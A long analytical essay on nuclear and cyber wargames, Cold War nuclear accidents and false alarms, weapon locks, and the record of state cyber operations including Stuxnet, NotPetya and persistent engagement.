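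The Americans had expected their limited strikes to persuade the Soviets to accept a ceasefire. NATO's doctrine set out what a commander should do if direct defence failed, and then if deliberate escalation failed, but it depended on the other side choosing to stop at some point between those stages. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Weinberger and Vessey then discarded several ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing missiles before the enemy's have landed). NATO did not renounce first use, so the change was mainly in what the two officials were prepared to order.

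The evidence from this game is limited because the Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted report, and most of the story comes from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Jones takes the outcome as evidence that the Americans misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But Americans also played the Soviets, working from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so the game showed only that one group of Americans could not predict what another group would do when playing the Soviets. That still casts doubt on nuclear signaling, because two teams from the same country should have found it easier to understand each other than two governments at war would.

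Real signalling between the blocs went no better. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, the two superpowers held over 200 land-based nuclear exercises between 1950 and 1990, and each side rarely understood the message the other intended. NATO preferred unscripted exercises, while the Warsaw Pact ran scripted drills. Soviet planners studied NATO's exercises and inferred that a war would escalate quickly.

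### Eligible Receiver

Officials could test part of the danger to computer networks directly. In June 1997, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes how the team used equipment and tools that anyone could obtain, got into Defense Department networks and seriously degraded the military's ability to command its forces. The team's chief targeting officer said that it had the defenders on the run by the third day and had used only about 30 per cent of what it could have done.

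The exercise also included attacks on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains that these took place only on paper, to set the scene, whereas the intrusion into the computers of US Pacific Command was real. This matters for the fear of an electronic Pearl Harbor because the NSA team demonstrated that military networks were badly defended, but the designers only assumed that the cities would go dark.

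The exercise also exposed an organisational failure. A Marine general on the defending side noted how hard it was to tell a crime from a directed attack, and so to decide whether the police or the military should respond. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending networks, a forerunner of US Cyber Command. Early that year teenagers had broken into Air Force computers, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing said the break-in confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of any effective warning system. The briefing was right about the weak defences, but neither the exercise nor the break-in was evidence that a hostile state would exploit them in the way the scenario described.

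### How people respond to a cyber attack

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, to find out whether they would treat a deadly cyberattack like a bombing. Each respondent read about an attack on important American infrastructure. The attacks varied in means (cyber, airstrike or nuclear) and severity. Kreps and Schneider reported in Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, that when the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported retaliating with airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55 per cent after an airstrike and 62 per cent after a nuclear attack.

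The scenarios described the same effects, so the means of attack mattered in itself, though it is less clear why. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to picture a cyber attack that kills thousands, or may doubt that anyone could identify the attacker. If doubt is the reason, the gap in responses might shrink once the attacker is known. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* adds that people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism, which makes the gap harder to explain, and tests whether the covertness of an attack accounts for it.

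Other surveys suggest that the reluctance has limits. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments about attacks in the United States, Britain and Israel, in which cyber attacks that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favour answering a cyber attack in kind and want a harsher response as damage and deaths increase. These results fit Kreps and Schneider's better than they first seem to, because 42 per cent support for airstrikes is substantial even though it is lower than 55 per cent.

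People choose much milder responses when no one has died. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a war game turned into a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent chose offensive cyber operations.

Officials in war games have behaved similarly to the online volunteers in survey experiments. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, written by Schneider for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the Naval War College's strategic games from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. Players were consistently restrained in using cyber operations, even though the adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players themselves changed from game to game. According to Kreps and Schneider's summary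 of the evidence, American decision-makers in these games were more likely to ignore a cyber attack than to answer it with military force. The games were not randomised, but their results are persuasive because they agree across such different conditions.

### Cyber weapons and nuclear command

A cyber attack on the systems that control a government's nuclear weapons might be an exception. Many scholars expected that a government that feared losing control of its weapons would fire them first. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this with 580 players in 115 teams, at eleven locations including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

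Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which had a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength, "Other State". In one scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the region as its own. In a more severe one, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit (a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and prevent a launch), a vulnerability of the same kind in its own system, both, or, as a control, neither. After discussing the crisis, each team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen kinds of action. No opponent replied and no umpire ruled on the results, so every team faced the same situation.

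| Team had | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Used the exploit, severe scenario | Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none to use | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the severe one, 9 per cent of teams did, all of which had the exploit. Players who knew that their own command system was vulnerable mostly became more careful. Some doubted that their weapons would work, which made them less willing to start a nuclear war. But several of these teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch, or to automate retaliation, which would make an accidental war more likely.

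The 9 per cent comes to about ten teams at most. If it was nine, and half of all teams had the exploit, chance alone would produce nine teams that all had it only about once in 500 tries, so the link between the exploit and nuclear use is probably real. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to a few teams and could easily be due to chance.

Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, because teams trusted the exploit although its description contained the same warnings as the description of the vulnerability. Some of that confidence came from the briefing, which gave the exploit a high probability of success. The researchers had deliberately made it stronger than any real weapon was likely to be. This supports their finding that fear did not lead to a first strike, since even an extreme vulnerability did not produce one. The finding about overconfidence is weaker as a result, but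 it still has some support, because over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit in the severe scenario wrote one into their plans anyway. In a follow-up, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a command network is built, and that highly centralised networks give an attacker the most to aim at.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reintroduced opponents through a game called Tantalus. A player chooses an action, receives any threats from the other players, and may then change course. This lets the researchers observe deterred attacks, which leave no trace in real life. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats of cyber retaliation changed players' plans less often than nuclear threats did. However, players planning a cyber attack were as likely to back down as players planning a conventional one. Players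 facing cyber attacks rarely tried to deter them, apparently because they considered the attacks inevitable. Early writers on cyber deterrence may therefore have been right that threats can work, even if they were wrong about which ones do.

### Reading the results together

Proud Prophet ended in general nuclear war, whereas over 90 per cent of Schneider's teams never used a nuclear weapon, even with an invading army on their territory. Schneider's teams had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, and the game stopped before anyone hit back. In Proud Prophet, most of the escalation came after that decision. People may be very reluctant to start a nuclear war and still be unable to stop one, which would explain both results.

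The players' instructions also differed. Weinberger's side followed an existing doctrine that called for nuclear weapons if the front gave way. Schelling had proposed the game to test such plans, so it had to reach a war to be useful. The invented cabinets had no doctrine to follow. One player, who headed a team's executive, reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use the arsenal.

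Across the cyber studies, people tend to regard a cyber attack as less serious than a physical one, which makes victims slow to retaliate and attackers quick to act. Many of Schneider's teams chose the exploit because they thought it less escalatory than an airstrike. Her game could not test whether a government that found its nuclear command system failing during an invasion would agree, because nobody played that government.

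Secrecy adds a problem specific to cyber games. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, point out that knowledge of cyber weapons is split among people who cannot freely share it, which distorts the scenarios and makes the resulting data hard to use. A designer who does not know what a weapon can do has to invent its effects, and players then respond to those invented effects.

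### What a game can establish

Schelling liked to point out that even the most imaginative person cannot list the things that would never occur to them. In a war game, opponents and umpires can supply some of these. A single game is enough to do this, just as one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Proud Prophet showed that a competent American team could follow NATO's doctrine exactly and end up in a general nuclear war. Eligible Receiver showed that nobody had decided who should respond to an ambiguous intrusion. Even in the experimental game, where the researchers had fixed the options in advance, teams invented weapons they did not have.

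No game can give the probability of a real war. Proud Prophet was played once and ended in general war, which would not be very surprising even if only a quarter of all possible plays ended that way. The larger problem is that even a thousand plays would only give a frequency for those players starting from that scenario, and nobody knows how often real crises start there. The players also know that nobody will die. This could make them bolder than real leaders, or it could leave them free to take the respectable option when a frightened leader would not, and there are no real nuclear wars to measure the bias against.

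The same caution applies to reassuring results. SCYLLA III-73 made limited nuclear use look manageable, as the games RAND criticised in the 1950s had made surprise attack look. An Atlantic Council essay, *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, warns American officials against treating cyber operations as a safe way out of a crisis over Taiwan. No two nuclear-armed equals have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and the essay finds nothing in the research to justify confidence that doing so would not escalate the crisis. Officials can reasonably cite the games as evidence that an isolated cyber attack is unlikely to start a war, but they have much less reason to rely on them once both sides have put their nuclear forces on alert.

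## Nuclear crises, accidents and false alarms

Nuclear doctrine assumed that governments would keep reliable control of their weapons and that leaders in a crisis would know roughly what they were facing. A second-strike force has to be ready at short notice, perhaps under a commander who has lost contact with his capital. This readiness helps make retaliation certain, but it also makes it easier for a weapon to go off by accident, for an officer to use one without orders, or for a false warning to start a war.

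### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 a U-2 photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal, and Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, the level of readiness just short of nuclear war. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles.

Kennedy's advisers assumed that those missiles had warheads. They did not know about another 98 warheads on the island, for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could use against an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified documents, lists 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American analysts spotted Luna launchers on 25 October and knew that they could fire nuclear warheads, but discounted the possibility that any such warheads were on the island. They mistook the cruise missiles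 for a conventional coastal defence weapon. Kennedy also did not know that 42,000 Soviet troops were on the island, the writer Michael Dobbs told The Moscow Times (2012).

On 27 October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed air strikes and an invasion of Cuba. Six days later their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, assured Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if no such weapons were used, but Taylor had no basis for an estimate if they were. He thought the Cubans would be "foolhardy" to use them, because the United States would answer with overwhelming nuclear force.

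Soviet commanders in Cuba needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles, but not the short-range ones. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that the commanders had oral permission to fire the short-range missiles at an American landing force. The defence minister never signed the draft order putting this in writing, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval. The Archive concludes that the Soviets would almost certainly have used the weapons in their first salvo anyway. The ban makes that less certain, but Moscow is unlikely to have sent it if it trusted its control over the commanders.

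The Soviet submarines near the blockade carried four nuclear torpedoes between them. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how the US Navy, unaware of these weapons, used signalling depth charges to force submarines to the surface. The crews were enduring extreme heat and equipment breakdowns. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer aboard the submarine B-59, described the night of 27 October at a conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive treats his account as implicit confirmation that the captain could have fired his nuclear torpedo. A recollection thirty-five years after the event is not enough to establish the popular version, in which Arkhipov personally prevented a nuclear war.

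American officials learned about the short-range warheads in January 1992, when Gribkov revealed them at a conference in Havana. He spoke of nine tactical missiles, Chang and Kornbluh report, and later documents raised the number of warheads to 98. McNamara, who had been Secretary of Defense during the crisis, was shocked. The documents also showed that the danger had lasted longer than previously thought. Khrushchev had meant to leave the short-range weapons in Cuba, and his envoy proposed training the Cubans to use them. The Soviets changed their minds in November 1962, after Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft. The warheads left by ship on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know they were on board.

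Soon after the crisis, in June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals, the hotline. Drafts of the idea had existed since 1954, according to PNND, a network of legislators who favour disarmament, and the crisis provided the final push. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation" and hoped for broader agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed that summer. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used the hotline to prevent misunderstandings about their fleet's movements. The hotline helped with the communication problem that both leaders had noticed, but Kennedy could not have learned about the 98 warheads through it, because the Soviets were hiding them.

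### Goldsboro, 1961

Before the late 1950s, crews could keep a bomb's fissile core separate from its explosives until they needed it. Newer "sealed-pit" bombs contained both, so aircraft could carry them ready for use. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes the Joint Chiefs, who called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor" and cited four separate control mechanisms, and a briefing officer who told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the probability "approaches zero". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety, were less confident, and wrote in 1959 that as long as the military wanted weapons ready for use, safety meant "playing percentages".

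In January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, both with arming switches set to "safe". As the aircraft came apart, it pulled out the pins that kept the first bomb's generator from starting. The generator supplied power, the pressure switches and timer operated, and the parachute opened. When the bomb hit the ground, the impact triggered a firing signal, but the arming switch blocked it. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed", but also damaged the contacts that the bomb needed to explode.

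Restricted Data (2013), a blog on nuclear history, quotes Sandia staff who said the first bomb could be described either as having worked as designed or as having been kept from exploding by its last switch after all the others had operated. They also mention some thirty incidents in which the same kind of switch had moved by accident. Arms Control Wonk (2013) quotes another Sandia engineer, who counted three of the bomb's four safety devices as failures.

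Having several safety devices is reassuring only if they fail independently. If four devices each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 100 million. But if a crash defeats three of them at once, the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100. These figures are invented, but the Goldsboro crash did defeat several devices at once.

The Air Force kept flying armed bombers around the clock until 1968, when it stopped after two more crashes, in Spain and Greenland. A review then set a new standard that the risk of an accidental detonation anywhere in the arsenal should be no more than one in a million a year. By the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers had found that they could not determine how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident. Senior officials decided that, since no bomb had gone off by accident, they could study the matter further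 and improve safety gradually. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted in principle that four types of weapon needed urgent attention, but Sandia's safety historian was still worried about those four in 1987.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Wohlstetter and colleagues were willing to let bombers take off on a few false alarms a year. Bombers can turn back, but by 1979 the United States also had a thousand Minuteman missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch.

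On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watched for missiles. NORAD had been using the simulation to test its computers. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Missile crews received preliminary warnings, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Radars and satellites had detected nothing, so the commanders cancelled the alert. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the fault.

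The 1980 faults had a different cause. To check that the lines worked, NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centres a count of incoming missiles, which was normally zero. On 28 May, displays at two centres briefly showed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles, and officers dismissed the readings. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from conflicting official accounts.

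| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | The display clears, and crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
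| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a routine conference of command centres |
| 2:49 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference, which can include the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

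NORAD returned its computers to the same configuration to reproduce the error, and it recurred on 6 June. Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again. The command centres agreed within four minutes that there was no attack, but Strategic Air Command's alert lasted seventeen minutes.

The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip that put 2s where there should have been zeros. That does not explain the 9,000 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again. Brown warned that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but he expected "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible.

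Brown had some evidence for this. Officers consulted independent sensors in both years, and the highest-level conference, which brings in the president, never met. Starting a bomber's engines is also easy to undo. But on 3 June officers could see that the satellites and radars showed nothing, and they still spent half an hour working through procedures. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little, and that it would help even less if the display came from an AI system whose reasoning nobody could check.

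The false alarms also reached the White House. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting that 250 missiles were coming, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from waking President Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the time of the calls better.

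Brown could vouch only for the American side. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the administration sent a reply that one State Department adviser considered snotty. In the 1980s the Soviets developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a retaliatory strike semi-automatically if an attack killed their leaders. It met Brodie's requirement for assured retaliation by relying less on the human judgement that Brown trusted.

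### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people the lock should stop, but notes that it was originally meant to stop allies. The lock does not prevent false alarms, and it addresses a different danger from the one at Goldsboro.

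The pressure to put locks on nuclear weapons came from Congress and the weapons laboratories. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in late 1960 and found that American custody of the weapons there was largely token. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising them, suggested an electronic lock in case someone seized the weapons in what the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, called a "Colonel's Revolt", and the laboratories soon developed one. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces (White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962)).

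The Joint Chiefs accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might get hold of, but resisted them elsewhere. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then their chairman, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American forces could be "disarmed in effect" if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. The objection was reasonable for anyone who took second-strike theory seriously. Holifield had found that one base relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander, and he also opposed locks on weapons aboard American ships.

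In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision about the missiles in silos. Their launch centres had a panel for an unlocking code, but according to Blair (2015), a former launch officer, the code was eight zeros until 1977 and the crews knew it. The Air Force denies that anyone ever used such a code. Blair's evidence is strong. A 1973 manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. Strategic Air Command introduced real codes when it wanted to save money by using fewer crews and letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, which meant relaxing the rule that the two must always watch each other. In 1992 a federal committee was still assessing whether weapons at sea should have coded controls, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee*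 (2026).

### What a near miss is evidence of

The political scientist Scott Sagan used this record to test two theories of accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. High reliability theory holds that a well-run organisation can compensate for human error. Sagan's list of what such an organisation needs includes leaders who put safety first, backup systems, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training, and a habit of learning from mistakes (Understanding Society, *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

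No nuclear weapon has gone off by accident in the more than sixty years since Goldsboro, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended harmlessly. Both facts fit either theory. At Goldsboro, one switch held while other safety devices failed, so optimists and pessimists can both cite the accident. The record offers more evidence on whether backups help and whether organisations learn, where the theories disagree.

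Sagan argues that backups can cause trouble. The 1980 alarms came from a message meant to test the lines. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because everyone assumed that someone else had checked them. In *On the Brink*, his review of a history of nuclear accidents in The American Scholar, Sagan adds that each extra precaution can give operators false confidence. Still, independent satellites and radars, themselves a backup, ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

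Sagan has the better case on learning. NORAD did avoid launching fighters in June 1980, and it changed the format of its message afterwards. But officials tended to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the warning system was also at fault, and the Air Force took seven years after Goldsboro to stop flying armed bombers. The National Security Archive reports Sagan's point that the alarms came in relatively calm periods. Officers might have reacted differently if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time, or during a crisis like the one over Cuba.

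Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the findings of high reliability research apply to complex, high-risk systems, and propose analysing the safety of the whole system instead. Their approach leaves more room to improve safety than Perrow's theory does.

Others credit deterrence for the absence of nuclear war. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of this view, argued that leaders can easily picture the catastrophe and will therefore avoid even a small risk of it. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports this view, since Kennedy chose a blockade over an invasion and Khrushchev backed down. But the Soviet warheads that would have made an invasion dangerous could not deter anyone while Moscow kept them secret. Deterrence also cannot keep a bomb from exploding when its aircraft breaks up. McNamara said that an explosion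 at Goldsboro had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". Deterrence and luck may each explain part of the record, because they concern different dangers.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The long peace between nuclear powers does not prove that the risk of nuclear war is small. If each year carries the same independent probability of nuclear war, *p*, the probability of getting through eighty years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. This is about 92 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent, and about 45 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent.

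So eighty years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. Yet the difference matters a great deal for the future, because the chance of a nuclear war in the next eighty years is about 8 per cent at the lower risk and 55 per cent at the higher. The record does count strongly against very high risks, because at 3.7 per cent a year the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would be only 5 per cent.

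The risk of nuclear war has varied from year to year. If the Cuban crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war and every other year had none, the overall chance of avoiding war would be the same as under a steady risk of about 0.5 per cent a year. We could then learn little about the next crisis from a long quiet period.

Counting near misses gives only limited help in estimating the risk of nuclear war. NORAD estimated that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it had not recorded these events before June 1980. At 2.5 a year, they would produce a 1 per cent yearly risk of war if 1 in 250 led to war, and a 0.1 per cent risk if 1 in 2,500 did. A hundred harmless alarms in a row would be unsurprising in either case.

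The officials who put off safety changes in the mid-1970s had even less evidence. Sealed-pit bombs had been in service for under twenty years. Even if the yearly risk of an accidental detonation had been 1 per cent, ten thousand times the 1968 standard, the chance of twenty years without one would have been about 82 per cent.

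## The record of cyber operations and the war in Ukraine

Players in the cyber war games had to imagine what their weapons would do, but governments have been using real ones for more than twenty years. Researchers' records of these operations can be used to check three early claims: that the main danger is a single massive surprise attack, that attacking is easier than defending, and that victims can identify an attacker in time to punish it.

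### Counting incidents

Cyber attacks are easy to miscount. In August 2017 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency tweeted a picture of an online map that supposedly showed cyber attacks under way around the world. As Valeriano and Maness (2018) point out in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, the map came from a security company and probably showed automated programs probing decoy computers.

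The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness had been working on an alternative since 2010. Their dataset covers cyber incidents between states with a recent history of hostility. The attacker must be a government or have a government's approval, and the target must be a government body or something that matters to national security, such as a power grid, a defence contractor or a major news organisation. They wait at least a year before coding an incident and need two sources that support blaming a state. Three other coders checked their work, and fifteen military officers reviewed the more subjective judgements, such as whether an operation had succeeded.

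Valeriano and Maness published early results in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, 2012). They found that only 20 of 124 active rivals engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, with 95 attacks in all. They rated severity on a five-step scale from minimal damage to deaths. The worst cases, the Stuxnet worm and a spying program called Flame, reached the middle step.

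The table shows two later versions. Disruption means things like knocking websites offline, and degradation means damaging what the target can do.

| Years covered | Incidents | Espionage | Disruption | Degradation | Target changed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | 192 | 51% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 2000–2020 | 433 | 61% | 28% | 10.7% | 2.8% |

The second row comes from the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, by Maness, Valeriano and three colleagues. It also gives figures for an intermediate version of the dataset, with 266 incidents and a concession rate of 4.5 per cent. Both 4.5 per cent of 266 and 2.8 per cent of 433 come to about twelve, so the 167 extra incidents seem to have added no concessions. The rate slightly understates how often coercion works, because it includes espionage, which does not usually involve a demand. But even if all twelve concessions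 came from the 39 per cent of incidents that were not espionage, only about 7 per cent of those incidents produced one. On a new ten-point severity scale, where ten is mass death, a few incidents reached five or six and none went higher.

So far, the pattern looks much more like steady losses from neglected precautions than like Pearl Harbor. Valeriano and Maness cite a study which found that people used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" to discuss an actual event only a third of the time.

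The dataset can't include intrusions that nobody detected, and it leaves out attempts that failed. Valeriano and Maness argue that hidden operations eventually come to light and that those that do are a representative sample. It is hard to see how anyone could check this, and the best-hidden operations are probably the most skilled. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF (2016), a forum for historians and political scientists, objected that looking only at pairs of rival states misses much of what happens online, where private groups are often more important. For example, a dataset of state rivalries excludes the criminal gang's attack that led the operator of a major American fuel pipeline to shut it for several days in 2021. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, a broader European collection, lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024, about eight times as many as this dataset, though over a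 period four years longer.

The claim that cyber attackers are hard to identify is partly right. Valeriano and Maness think people overstate the difficulty, because attackers leave traces in their language, tools and motives, and security companies like to publish what they find. But their data cannot show how often identification fails, because they exclude attacks whose source was not identified. They criticise the Council on Foreign Relations for a looser list, in which 74 per cent of entries either lack a named culprit or include hedges like "possibly". That figure still gives a rough idea of how often outsiders are unsure. Researchers can wait a year for an attacker to be identified, but that is a long time for a government that has promised to retaliate.

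### Stuxnet and the sceptics

Stuxnet shows how much work a serious cyberattack could take. The worm made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The United States and Israel allegedly built it as an alternative to Israeli air strikes. The plant was not connected to the internet, so the worm had to get in on portable drives. Its designers used four previously unknown software flaws and needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Outside analysts estimate that it wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced.

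Rebecca Slayton, who criticised policymakers for never measuring the balance between offence and defence, tried to measure it for Stuxnet. She concluded that the operation very probably cost the attackers much more than the defence cost Iran. She also estimated that both sides valued the outcome at perhaps a hundred times those costs, so expense is unlikely to have been decisive. Her estimate still counts against William Lynn's claim that a dozen programmers could threaten a superpower.

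Two political scientists had broader doubts. Thomas Rid argued in a 2012 article, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, that an act of war has to be violent, serve a purpose and be political. He found no cyber attack that met all three conditions, and he classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His argument is partly about definitions, and an attack can do great harm without counting as an act of war. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the damage from a cyber attack is usually temporary, so it matters only if the attacker has forces ready to exploit it. He expected cyber weapons to be most useful to states that were already strong.

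NotPetya does the most to qualify the lesson of Stuxnet. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya needed far less preparation than Stuxnet, and it relied partly on a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Much of the effort behind Stuxnet evidently went into precision. One explanation, from Maschmeyer (2022) in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, is that cyber operations depend on secretly exploiting someone else's system, so an attacker who wants more speed, damage or control usually has to give up some of the other two. He concludes that these operations become less effective as their goals become more urgent and important.

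By contrast, Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, argues in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021) that attackers have had the advantage across the whole internet for decades. He was writing just after the discovery of a severe flaw in log4j, a widely used piece of software. The sceptics can accept most of his argument. Attackers do get into networks easily, but they rarely get an opposing government to do what they want.

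### Persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett drew a different lesson from the spying and minor disruption. They argue that deterrence is the wrong main strategy because most cyber activity falls below the level of an armed attack, where threats of military retaliation do not apply. But small operations add up, and *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) argues that campaigns can achieve strategic results without war. China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter is a plausible example, since states do not go to war over stolen files. Kissinger had similarly complained that some Soviet moves were too small to justify massive retaliation.

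The two men also argue that software changes constantly, so old weaknesses close and new ones open, and that every state is always in contact with its rivals because they share the same internet. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, which they wrote with Emily Goldman for The National Interest, argues that security "rests on seizing and sustaining the initiative", because a government that waits for an attack serious enough to punish will lose ground in the meantime. Their 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*, goes further and says that deterrence theory can neither explain nor manage most of what states do online.

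American policy changed along these lines in 2018. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, made it easier for the military to approve its own cyber operations, and US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement. NSI's *How strategy must align* (2023) quotes the command's definition, which is to thwart hostile campaigns by "continuously anticipating and exploiting their vulnerabilities" while protecting its own. The military part, defending forward, means acting in foreign networks before an attack reaches American ones.

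Threatening retaliation works only if the opponent decides to hold back, while persistent engagement is supposed to work whatever the opponent decides, by breaking its tools and access or by warning its targets. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, according to press reports, Cyber Command cut off the internet connection of a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the previous election. This did not depend on persuading the company to stop. The approach still requires knowing whose network to disrupt, but not convincing the world of it or waiting until the damage is done.

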